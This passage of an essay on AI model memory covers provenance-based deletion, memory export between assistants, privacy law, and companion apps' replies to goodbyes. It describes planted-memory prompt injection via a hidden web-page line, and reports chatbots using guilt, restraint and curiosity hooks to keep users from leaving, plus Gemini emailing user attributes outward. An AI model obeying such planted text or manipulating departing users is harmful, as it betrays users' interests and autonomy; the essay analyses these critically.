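Reply 6 survives in the right-hand column because the model saw neither message 1 nor anything derived from it. Messages 3, 5 and 7 survive in both columns because the user wrote them. Choosing which messages the model sees saves only one reply here. But if Maya had mentioned her penicillin allergy in her first week and the model had seen her whole history each time it replied, deleting that remark would delete every reply she had received in two years.

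A short context alone does not prevent this. Suppose the model receives only the last five messages. When it writes reply 8, message 1 is out of range, but reply 4, which it wrote with message 1 in its context, is still included. The location can pass from one reply to the next long after the original message has dropped out. Even if the context always includes just the previous exchange, every reply is linked to the one before it, so deleting one message means deleting all the replies that follow.

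### What DeLLM deletes and what it costs

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model. For each question, it searches the stored messages, passes at most five relevant ones to the model, and records which ones it passed. A stored item's provenance is the record of which earlier messages it was derived from and whose they were. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM uses these records to find and delete everything derived from it, directly or indirectly.

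In the main test, 100 invented people each told the assistant ten things about themselves and then asked it to forget one. An ordinary agent that kept the whole conversation in its context still answered 96% of questions about the fact it was asked to forget when it ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and 98.5% when it ran on GPT-5 nano. DeLLM answered 2.5% with either model.

Ohrimenko also asked the same questions of a model with no memory, a control that FORGETMENOT lacked. That model got 1% to 2% right, so DeLLM's 2.5% is close to guessing. On a second set of questions, about invented authors, the model with no memory and DeLLM after deletion each got about a third right. Guessing rates depend on the questions, which is a good reason to measure them every time.

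Deletion did not lower DeLLM's accuracy on the facts that people wanted to keep. It stayed at 100% for the invented people and rose by six to nine points for the authors, perhaps because there was less irrelevant text left to retrieve. But DeLLM can lose accuracy even before anything is deleted, because it shows the model so little text. On a set of 100 existing conversations, it answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano and 69% with GPT-5 nano, against 84% and 76% when the models saw the whole conversation. On the longer material about the authors, DeLLM did better than full context, by 21 points with GPT-4.1 nano and two with GPT-5 nano.

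That drawback is probably acceptable for an assistant, but these tests were easier than real use. People in the tests specified exactly which statement to delete, while a real user might write "forget what I said about my mother", and the system would have to work out which messages that covers. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to delete, with the reasons, and asking them to confirm.

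DeLLM also doesn't track links between the user's own messages. If the user had separately mentioned running beside the Seine, that message would remain after "I live in Paris" was deleted. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they inferred deleted facts from messages that never stated them. No record of what the model saw can fix this, because the user gave the clue in two separate messages.

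### Saved memories and summaries

The same reasoning applies to anything the model writes about a user, such as a saved memory or a memory summary. Each belongs to the dependence set of every message the model saw when writing it. Current products do not delete on that principle. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, found many controls in ChatGPT but little public information about where derived memories come from or how far a deletion spreads.

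Deleting a chat now removes less of what Claude remembers from it. Claude's older memory system removed a deleted chat from its summary within 24 hours. In the system that has replaced it for most users, entries made from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The new system lists every topic it has stored, so a user can find the remaining entries if she checks.

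Notes made from a deleted message can reveal as much as the message itself. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in long conversations and had a language model write notes from them in the form of summaries and facts. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly. The researchers then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and simulated a thief who had stolen the storage and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the thief recovered something about 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting every item under its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages barely helped, because the thief could still learn about 67 secrets from the model's notes.

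The paper's own system, Linera, builds the key for each memory from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying a message's key therefore makes every memory derived from that message unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them first. With Linera, the thief recovered none of the 71 secrets.

The drawback is that the assistant can lose many other memories too. Suppose a user deletes a random share p of her messages. A memory that draws on f messages survives only if she deletes none of them, and the chance of that is about (1 − p)^f. If she deletes 1% of her messages, a memory that draws on four has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that draws on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, memories written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on about 180 messages each, and deleting 1% of the messages destroyed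 73.0% of those memories. When the model wrote memories from four messages at a time, the loss was only 3.8%.

Ameur and colleagues also tried deleting only the memories that seemed closely related to the message, by linking each memory to the three most similar items in its context. This deleted far fewer memories, but with the session-level notes the thief could still learn the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets.

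Rewriting works better. After deleting 1% of the messages, Ameur and colleagues had the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. They scored the assistant's answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 with the rewritten memories. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) addresses the problem that one rewritten memory may depend on another that also needs rewriting, so the system has to repair them in the right order.

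This suits ChatGPT's memory summary, which a background process rewrites anyway. After a deletion, the process would have to rebuild the summary from the remaining chats, because working from the old summary could carry the deleted fact into the new one.

The entry about Maya's marriage needs provenance in the other direction, from the entry back to the chats that led to it. Deleting the entry does not stop the system from inferring it again from the same chats. With provenance, the system could show her those chats and let her delete them too or tell it not to draw that conclusion again. Tom's interest in the entry is a different question, which arises if the couple separate.

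### Data in the model's weights

Neither DeLLM nor Linera can remove what a model has learned in training. They work because chats and memories are separate items and the system can record which ones it gave the model, whereas anything learned from a chat in training is spread through the weights. Taken literally, the dependence set of any chat in the training data would include the whole model and everything the model had written since.

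Machine unlearning means removing the influence of training data from a model. The exact method is to retrain the model, or part of it, without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods need less. They estimate how the data changed the parameters and adjust them to compensate, but Ohrimenko cites research in which it was still possible to extract supposedly unlearned data from the adjusted model.

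A provider may have to remove the same chat from both the assistant's memory and the model's parameters. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes doing both together, by deleting dependent items from memory while reducing what the parameters expose.

### What an honest deletion notice can promise

"Deleted" can mean that the assistant has stopped using something, or that the company has erased it. DeLLM's definition allows a provider merely to mark a message as unavailable. Mem0, an open-source memory layer that Ameur and colleagues examined, was worse because it wrote the text of each deleted memory into a history table. In both cases, a company could truthfully say that its assistant no longer used the item, but not that it had erased it. A notice should therefore give the date the assistant stopped using the item and the date the company erased it.

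The provider should set the first date by testing. It can plant canaries in its own test accounts, delete the canaries, and ask about them every day until the assistant stops recalling them. An account that never had the canaries can serve as a control. If this takes a week, the notice should give that figure. The erasure date has to cover backups and logs, and the notice should mention any legal duty that could delay erasure.

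A provider cannot delete every copy of what an assistant remembered. Jarin and colleagues also gave Gemini access to email while its memory was on, and it included 59 of the 83 attributes in emails to an outside address at least once. Deleting the memory afterwards would not retrieve those emails. A provider also cannot promise that the assistant will never infer a deleted fact again from messages the user has kept.

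Suppose Maya deletes the chat in which she asked about her mother's diagnosis. If her assistant kept provenance records, an honest notice might read:

> We have deleted this chat and the two memories we made from it, and rewritten your summary without them. The assistant no longer uses the deleted chat or memories. We will erase all remaining copies from our systems, including backups, within 30 days, unless the law requires us to keep them. Other chats may still reveal the same information. If you allowed training, models we have already trained may still reflect this chat.

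A provider without provenance records could not honestly write the first sentence. It would have to tell Maya that memories made from the chat may still exist and show her where to look for them.

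## A user takes the memory to another assistant

Suppose Maya wants to switch from ChatGPT to a rival without explaining her job, diet and family again. Anthropic launched an import tool for Claude at the start of March 2026, and Google launched two for Gemini on 26 March. None of them connects directly to ChatGPT. Android Authority reported that Gemini users have to move the data from their old assistant by hand.

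### A prompt or an archive

Claude's import tool is mainly a prompt (Willison, 2026). Maya copies it from Claude's settings and pastes it into ChatGPT. The prompt instructs ChatGPT to list, without summarising, every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations, with dates and in Maya's own words where possible. ChatGPT must also say at the end whether the list is complete. Maya pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the tool as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

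Gemini's first method works the same way, but its prompt asks the old assistant to "sum up" what it knows, so the reply may be less detailed. With the second method, Maya downloads her chat history from ChatGPT as a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini, where she can search and continue the old chats. Sanglaji (2026) explained this at the launch in *Make the switch*. The limits below come from Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* and from Anthropic's instructions.

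| | Claude, pasted list | Gemini, pasted list | Gemini, uploaded chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Key facts, preferences and instructions | Key facts, preferences and relationships | Whole conversations |
| Loses | The chats, and perhaps details unrelated to work | The chats and much of the original wording | Whatever the old assistant stored outside its chats |
| Size limit | None stated | None stated | 5 GB per ZIP file, five files a day |
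| Who can use it | All plans, on the web and desktop | Adults with personal accounts | Adults with personal accounts |

Google at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. PPC Land dates the UK launch to 29 April 2026, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports a wider European release.

OpenAI offers no separate export for ChatGPT's memory. Users can copy the memory summary or request a ZIP file of their data. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file contains the chat history and "other relevant account data". It can take seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Memory does not transfer even between two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* suggests uploading the old conversations to a new chat, but ChatGPT can consult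 them only in that chat.

Moving from Claude to ChatGPT takes more work. ChatGPT's desktop app can import skills (reusable sets of instructions) and work settings, but not memory. *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), a guide for the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*, recommends exporting the Claude chats, asking Claude to condense them into a file, uploading that file to ChatGPT and telling ChatGPT which facts to save.

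The ChatGPT archive may hold more of the memory than OpenAI's description suggests. Dash and colleagues studied files that 80 users had received. The chats in those files recorded each saved memory as ChatGPT wrote it, so the researchers could trace each memory to the message that triggered it. If the ordinary export has the same records, a patient user could rebuild the old list of saved memories, including where each came from. The newer memory summary probably can't be traced this way, because a background process writes it outside any chat.

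### Why the pasted list is incomplete

The prompt method relies on the old assistant to describe its own memory, but the software usually fetches only stored text that seems relevant to the question. "List everything" has no specific topic, so it is a poor search query. A remark about penicillin from 18 months ago may be in storage and still not reach the model.

Anthropic's prompt ends by asking the model to confirm that the list is complete, but the model can check the list only against its context, which leaves out anything the software failed to fetch. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, indirect prompts could bring out health details that direct questions missed, so a single request may well be incomplete. Nobody seems to have measured how much Anthropic's prompt misses.

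A long answer may still be incomplete. TechRadar's *'Sum up what you know about me'* describes trying Google's prompt on ChatGPT and getting an "almost worryingly thorough list". The test did not compare the list with the stored data, so it shows that ChatGPT had a lot to list but not whether it left anything out.

Copying the memory summary isn't enough either. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and some from sources it doesn't display individually. Maya would do better to copy the summary, run the prompt, and then ask ChatGPT separately about health, family, money and work. She should also keep the ZIP file, since it is the only one of these that doesn't depend on what ChatGPT selects.

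### The old provider keeps its copy

Importing a memory copies it and removes nothing from the old service. OpenAI keeps Maya's chats, saved memories and summary until she deletes them. Under Article 20 of the EU's GDPR, using the right to portability does not affect the right to erasure, so a request to export data does not count as a request to delete it.

The move also creates new copies. ChatGPT's answer to the import prompt becomes another chat in Maya's history, one that collects facts previously scattered over two years of conversations. The ZIP file stays in her downloads folder. Gemini opens a new chat for the pasted list and saves its contents to memory. If Maya later wants to delete her mother's diagnosis, she will have to check all of these places.

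The user should export her memory from the old assistant, import it into the new one, and ask the new assistant about a few facts that matter. She should close the old account only when she is satisfied with the answers, because she cannot reopen it.

The new company's rules apply to whatever a user brings. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training its models. Someone who turned training off in ChatGPT could therefore make two years of chats available for training by uploading them to Gemini. She should check Gemini's settings before uploading them.

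Google lets users delete imported chats one by one, or a whole upload at once, but only after they have uploaded everything. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Selective Memory, a tool that lets users choose what to share before they upload. It was built by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, and runs on the user's computer. It reads a ChatGPT or Claude export, flags conversations that may be sensitive, and produces a new file without the parts the user rejects. Because it searches for keywords and simple patterns, it would probably catch "diagnosis" but could miss a conversation in which Maya's unhappiness shows only in her complaints. Users also have to install Python and review conversations individually, which few people with a two-year archive will do. The Center built the tool as a demonstration, to persuade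 AI companies to add the same step to their own tools.

### False and planted memories

An import can carry mistakes from one assistant to the next. If ChatGPT had wrongly concluded that Maya was no longer allergic to penicillin, the error might appear in the pasted list, worded like every other entry. In ChatGPT, she could perhaps have traced the claim to an old chat. But Anthropic's format records each memory's date and content, not its source, so Claude cannot distinguish what Maya said from what ChatGPT guessed.

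Other people can also plant memories deliberately. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user who had only asked it to read the text. The word "remember" in the notes that Jarin and colleagues pasted had a similar but milder effect.

Suppose a packaging supplier hides a line on its website telling AI assistants to remember that the reader trusts this supplier most. Maya asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, and it saves the claim. Months later she exports her memories and pastes all 200 lines into Claude, including that one. Claude now has what looks like her own preference, and deleting it from ChatGPT won't remove it from Claude. A planted instruction could do more damage than a planted fact, since Anthropic's prompt requests standing rules of the form "always do X".

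No published study seems to have tested this attack on the import tools. Claude or Gemini may have filters that would catch some of it. But the import box accepts any text, even if no assistant wrote it, so anyone with a few minutes at Maya's unlocked laptop could also add entries.

蘇's instructions for the transfer file would prevent some of the honest mistakes. They tell Claude to date prices and project details, to list contradictions and outdated facts separately, and never to record its own suggestions as the user's decisions. The new assistant should label imported entries as imported, and ask the user to confirm any standing instruction before following it and any health fact before relying on it.

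### What European law lets a user take

Article 20 covers personal data that a person "provided". In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's national privacy regulators interpreted this to include data that a service observes as someone uses it, such as a search history or the heartbeat recorded by a fitness tracker. They excluded what the company infers or derives from that data, such as a credit score. The right therefore covers Maya's messages to ChatGPT and a log of when she used it, but not the conclusion that she is unhappy in her marriage.

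OpenAI could also argue that Article 20 does not cover some saved memories, even if Maya supplied the facts, because it bases some of its personalisation on its legitimate interests rather than on consent or a contract. This would matter little for her allergy, because OpenAI would still have to export the chat in which she mentioned it.

Maya could also request the system's conclusions about her under Article 15, which gives people a right to access their personal data and receive a copy, whatever legal basis the company relies on. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on that right expressly include inferred data, such as the results of personalisation, so she could probably obtain the entry about her marriage.

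The copy under Article 15 has to be in a commonly used electronic form, but it need not be the structured, machine-readable file that Article 20 requires. This difference matters less with assistants than it used to. *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), points out that AI services may be able to import data in any format and interpret it. DTI is a nonprofit that promotes portability and has Google among its partners. If DTI is right, Maya could request her inferred data under Article 15, receive a PDF, and give that to Claude.

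Neither right to a copy may adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. In the regulators' view, a user may take data about other people for personal purposes, but the new provider may not use it for its own purposes, such as profiling them. The regulators did not read the rule as requiring companies to remove every mention of another person, which would make most emails and chats impossible to export. Google's use of imported chats for training is hard to reconcile with the regulators' view when those chats describe other people.

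Article 20 also entitles people to have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is technically feasible. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) says direct transfers remain rare and casts doubt on whether technical infeasibility is still a plausible excuse.

### Other laws and proposals

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than the GDPR for the largest platforms. It requires free, continuous and real-time portability of both the data users provide and the data their activity on the service generates. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but only once the European Commission has designated a particular service. DTI reported in March 2026 that the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute and others had asked the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots. Until it does, users have to rely on the GDPR.

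In the United States, California entitles people to a portable copy of information a business obtained from them, though the business may not have to supply its inferences in that form. Connecticut amended its privacy law, effective July 2026, to expressly include inferences in the right of access. Utah's Digital Choice Act imposes stronger portability duties, but on social media services, and several other states have considered similar bills. None of these laws was written with an assistant's memory in mind.

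DTI would make more data portable than Article 20 does. *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) repeated DTI's general principle that portability should focus on "user-created content". DTI's 2025 principles for AI cover any personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not model weights or training data. On a natural reading, such personal data includes the system's conclusions about a user. DTI also wants services to exchange data directly, on equal terms and through an open technical standard, and to check each other's security first.

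In September 2026, DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete". One difficulty is that assistants increasingly work as agents, and their information about a user may be spread across memory, files, tools and permissions. A standard file format for chats would miss much of this information.

A more ambitious idea is to keep the memory outside the assistant. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes a memory hub that the user chooses. Different assistants would read from it and write to it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. Maya could then change assistants without exporting anything. But a hub would also put the whole memory of her in one place, where a thief could steal it or a court could demand it, and an assistant could still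 keep copies of what it had read.

### Maya's six entries

If Maya lives in Europe, Article 20 treats her entries roughly as follows. OpenAI may export more than the law requires, as long as it respects other people's rights.

| Entry | Must OpenAI export it? | Whose claim does it raise? | Should Maya take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Yes, at least in the original chat | Nobody else's | Yes |
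| Her mother's diagnosis | Probably, as part of Maya's own chats | Her mother's | Only if she still needs help with it |
| Client's price list | No, since it isn't personal data | The client's and her employer's | No |
| Joint mortgage | Yes, at least in the original chat | Tom's, though he knows about it already | Yes, if it is up to date |
| Unhappy in her marriage | No, but she can probably get a copy | Tom's | No, unless she wants it used |
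| Prefers short answers | Yes if she said so, perhaps not if the system worked it out | Nobody else's | Yes |

The tools do not make these distinctions. Claude's import might drop the allergy, because it is unrelated to work and Claude's memory leaves out health by default. Maya should check for the allergy after the move and add it if it is missing. The import could well keep a client's prices. With Gemini, it is easy to import the mother's diagnosis by accident, because the upload includes every conversation in the file.

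### Should an export include the system's conclusions?

Anthropic's prompt already asks for inferences, since it requests any context the old assistant has "learned" about the user. The pasted list can therefore mix the assistant's conclusions with the user's own statements without labeling which is which. Companies have to decide whether to export inferences openly, with labels, or let users get them through prompts like this one.

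The usual argument for exporting an assistant's conclusions about a user is that leaving them behind locks the user in. An assistant that has adapted to someone's habits is hard to give up, even for a better one. TechRadar makes this point about preferences in general, some of which, like Maya's liking for short answers, the user may never have stated. It is uncertain how much the conclusions add, though. DTI thought in 2024 that differences between models probably shape a user's experience far more than personal data does. A new assistant can also draw its own conclusions from the old chats, so lock-in is a strong reason to export the chats but a weaker one to export the conclusions.

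A better reason to let users export their memory is that they can then see what the assistant has recorded about them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that people can do little to see or correct how personalised systems represent them. Maya cannot dispute the entry about her marriage if she has never seen it. But OpenAI only needs to show her the entry, and she may not want to pass it on to Google.

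The main argument against transferring an assistant's inferences is that they may be wrong. A guess that ChatGPT made from one bad week could stay in Maya's records for years, and each transfer would make it harder to check against the chats that might disprove it. Labeling guesses and recording their sources would help, since an entry marked "inferred from three chats in May" is easier to doubt than one that says "is unhappy in her marriage".

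Companies can also object that their conclusions about users reveal how their systems work. That may be true of a detailed scoring method, but a sentence about Maya's marriage reveals very little. Dash and colleagues also trained or prompted open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to the real entries, so a competitor with enough exported chats could already copy part of the method. European law lets companies protect trade secrets when they answer access requests, but they can't withhold everything for that reason.

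The entry could also distress Maya, or Tom if he opens the file. That is a reason to put conclusions in a separate file with a plain warning, and to send it only when the user asks. If the assistant withheld its conclusions, Maya would be spared from reading the entry, but the assistant would still be using it.

It is probably best to show users every conclusion on request, along with the chats behind it, and to transfer only the conclusions they select. The new assistant should treat these as unconfirmed. But even if Maya leaves out the marriage entry, Gemini could still draw the same conclusion from her chats if she uploads them all. She would have to remove the relevant chats first, and she would have to guess which ones they were if there was no record of which chats led to the conclusion.

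## A companion app answers a goodbye

People leave ChatGPT through a settings page, but companion app users often say goodbye to the chatbot first, which gives the app a chance to reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied those replies in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Most companion apps sell subscriptions or extras and some carry advertising, so their makers earn more when users stay.

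The team first searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness app. They also did so in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of some of the longest, so an app is most likely to receive a goodbye from its keenest users.

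### Six ways to delay someone

For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in conversations with six popular apps. After four exchanges, a script sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and coded all 1,200 by hand. None of the farewells came from a human user, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

PolyBuzz tried to delay the user in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which is run as a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

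The table shows the six tactics. The last two columns come from experiments in which the team tested five of them on people.

| Reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
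| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Asking what the user had for dinner (an invented example) | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care" or "Okay. That's all for now" | None | 0.23 | 45.6 |

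The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

### Curiosity and anger

De Freitas and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye and randomly varied Jessie's reply. Participants could stop there or continue for up to ten minutes, and did not know they would be paid for the extra time.

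All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was the promise of "one more thing", which raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60, the study's often-quoted 14-fold increase, and added about 80 seconds. Some of the increase was built into the design, since people had to write back to find out what the one more thing was.

Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of one more thing, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. With all five tactics, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which fits short, irritated replies. The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. About three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

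In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Those conversations were too short to show what happens after two years. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Guilt might well work on users in such relationships.

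In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it. The needy and controlling replies sharply increased that desire, but the curiosity hook did not. The hook, which kept people longest, therefore seemed to carry the least risk for the company. De Freitas said in an interview (Karpas, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) that people are bad at noticing the hook. When asked, though, participants in the third experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A later abstract of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who suspect manipulation respond less to curiosity.

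### What the study leaves open

The study looked at people ending a conversation, not closing an account. Someone who says good night to Replika probably expects to be back tomorrow, and the participants in the first two experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The audit also used new accounts or fresh chats, so the apps had almost no memory of the user to draw on, and their replies could have been sent to anyone. So the study can't show whether companies use accumulated memory to stop people leaving for good, or how well that would work.

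There is little evidence on either point. Facebook's deactivation page used to show photographs of the user's friends with a message that they would miss the user, which is close to an appeal to shared memories. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on social media sites that made people confirm a deletion by email or switch to a desktop browser. But nobody appears to have audited the deletion screens of companion apps, or the messages they send to people who have stopped opening them. A company could have plenty of material for such messages. The companion Miru, for example, keeps notes on its relationship with each user.

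### China's rules on leaving

China has the broadest rules on how a companion app may respond when someone leaves. Its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services came into force on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that three articles deal directly with endings:

- Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records and other past interaction data.
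- Article 19 requires an easy way to exit, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. Once the user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.
- Article 20 requires providers to tell users before ending a service or, if that is impossible, to publish a notice promptly.

Article 19 fits the farewell study closely. If "I'm heading off now" counts as a request to leave, all six tactics would break the rule, including the curiosity hook. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the reply made anyone feel guilty. But the article seems to cover leaving a session, and it doesn't mention closing an account.

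Article 16 is also unclear about inferences. It covers "interaction data" and gives chat records as the example, so it may not cover what the provider concluded from them. A Chinese user in Maya's position could delete the chats about her marriage but might not be able to make the provider delete what it inferred from them. The article does bar providers from training models on sensitive personal information in those chats without separate consent.

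The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve that kind of interaction. Maya's assistant would be hard to classify because she uses it for sales work and tells it about her mother. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that a writing assistant can become a confidant, and that the Measures leave much of the judgment to providers.

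The largest Chinese companies avoided the problem by removing the features that the Measures were most likely to cover. On the day the Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the personas that users had built in their Doubao and Qwen apps, and some users mourned them. Article 20 sets no minimum notice period. Just Security reports that users had ten days' notice, while Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, dates the notices to 3 June, about six weeks before the shutdown. Both companies told users to save important conversations by screenshot or export, and said they would clear the data later.

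Enforcement may be weak against companies of that size. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when a violation harms someone's health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a more serious threat. The firm thinks the Measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

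### American companion laws

California and New York both have laws on companion chatbots in force, but neither regulates how a chatbot may answer a goodbye. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the two laws with a draft of China's Measures and argues that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and leaves users to decide what relationship to have with it, except in extreme cases such as suicide.

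That description fits two newer state laws less well. Both laws, in Oregon and Washington, take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes them as a new generation that also deals with design and engagement. Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures against messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account. Washington's rule is similar but, in the bill text published by the Washington State Legislature, extends to "prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", which would cover some messages to lapsed users.

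These rules protect only minors. Oregon's applies if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. Washington's applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor or, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, if the chatbot is aimed at minors. Neither would protect Maya.

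The two laws also may not cover the most effective tactic in the farewell study, the curiosity hook. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress and doesn't ask for sympathy. Washington's list of banned techniques is open-ended, so a court might add curiosity hooks to it. Oregon's wording about goodbyes is harder to interpret that broadly. China's requirement that the service stop is better here, because it doesn't depend on lawmakers naming every emotion a company might exploit.

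### Rules on cancelling a subscription

Consumer law mostly deals with cancel buttons and billing. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies to provide simple ways to stop recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to go further with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. California's subscription law allows a company to show a retention offer to someone cancelling online, as long as a cancel button stays visible beside it.

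Since June 2026, most businesses that sell to consumers online in the European Union have had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period, usually 14 days. The button doesn't help someone who leaves after two years. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface design on online platforms, but a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside its definition of a platform.

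De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the FTC's description of dark patterns, which are designs that undermine a consumer's choices, and that they also resemble the manipulative techniques banned by the EU AI Act. The first comparison is convincing. The second is weaker because the Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Keeping someone talking for 80 extra seconds would rarely meet that standard, though persuading a lonely person to keep paying for years might.

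An adult who asks to close an account is therefore poorly protected in Europe and the United States. She can probably find the button to close it, but few rules restrict what the assistant may do with its memory of her before she presses it.

### Two messages to Maya

Suppose Maya tells her assistant that she wants to close her account. It could answer with this:

> Closing your account will delete your saved health notes, including the one about your penicillin allergy. You can download a copy first, or close the account now.

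Or it could answer with this:

> Your mum's scan is next week. I've been here since the day you told me about her diagnosis. Do you really want to face this without me?

Both messages use health information, could be true, and might make Maya hesitate. The second is wrong, but not because of its subject. If she had stored notes about her mother's treatment, a plain warning that she was about to lose them would be as useful as the allergy warning.

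A better test is whether the message achieves its purpose even if the user reads it and leaves anyway. The first message does, because by then Maya has either downloaded the record or decided that she doesn't need it. The second fails unless she stays. When a user is leaving, an assistant should use its memory of her only for messages that pass this test.

The promise of "one more thing" fails, because an app with something useful to tell Maya could just say it. An offer of three months at half price also works only if she stays, but it needn't use anything in the assistant's memory, and she can see what the company wants. The offer would be different if the company made it because the assistant's memory showed that she was worried about the mortgage.

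A message can pass the test and still make it harder to leave. The allergy warning should appear once, next to a button that closes the account. It should not add that a doctor might give her penicillin by mistake. Her doctor presumably has a separate record, and this would frighten her without telling her anything useful.

A company could test its own warnings with an experiment like the farewell study, but on people who are really closing their accounts, showing half of them the warning and half a plain confirmation. If the warning informs people, more of those who see it should download their records, and most should still leave. If more people stay but downloads hardly change, the company should suspect that the warning is pressuring them. Some people will stay for good reasons, so the company should also ask those who stayed, a few weeks later, whether they are glad they did.

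### When the user is in distress

Now suppose Maya writes at one in the morning, "I can't do this any more. Delete everything." She might mean using the app, caring for her mother, or living. Closing the account at once would follow her instruction but could leave her alone in danger. A friend might ask her to stay, but so would a company that only wanted to keep a customer.

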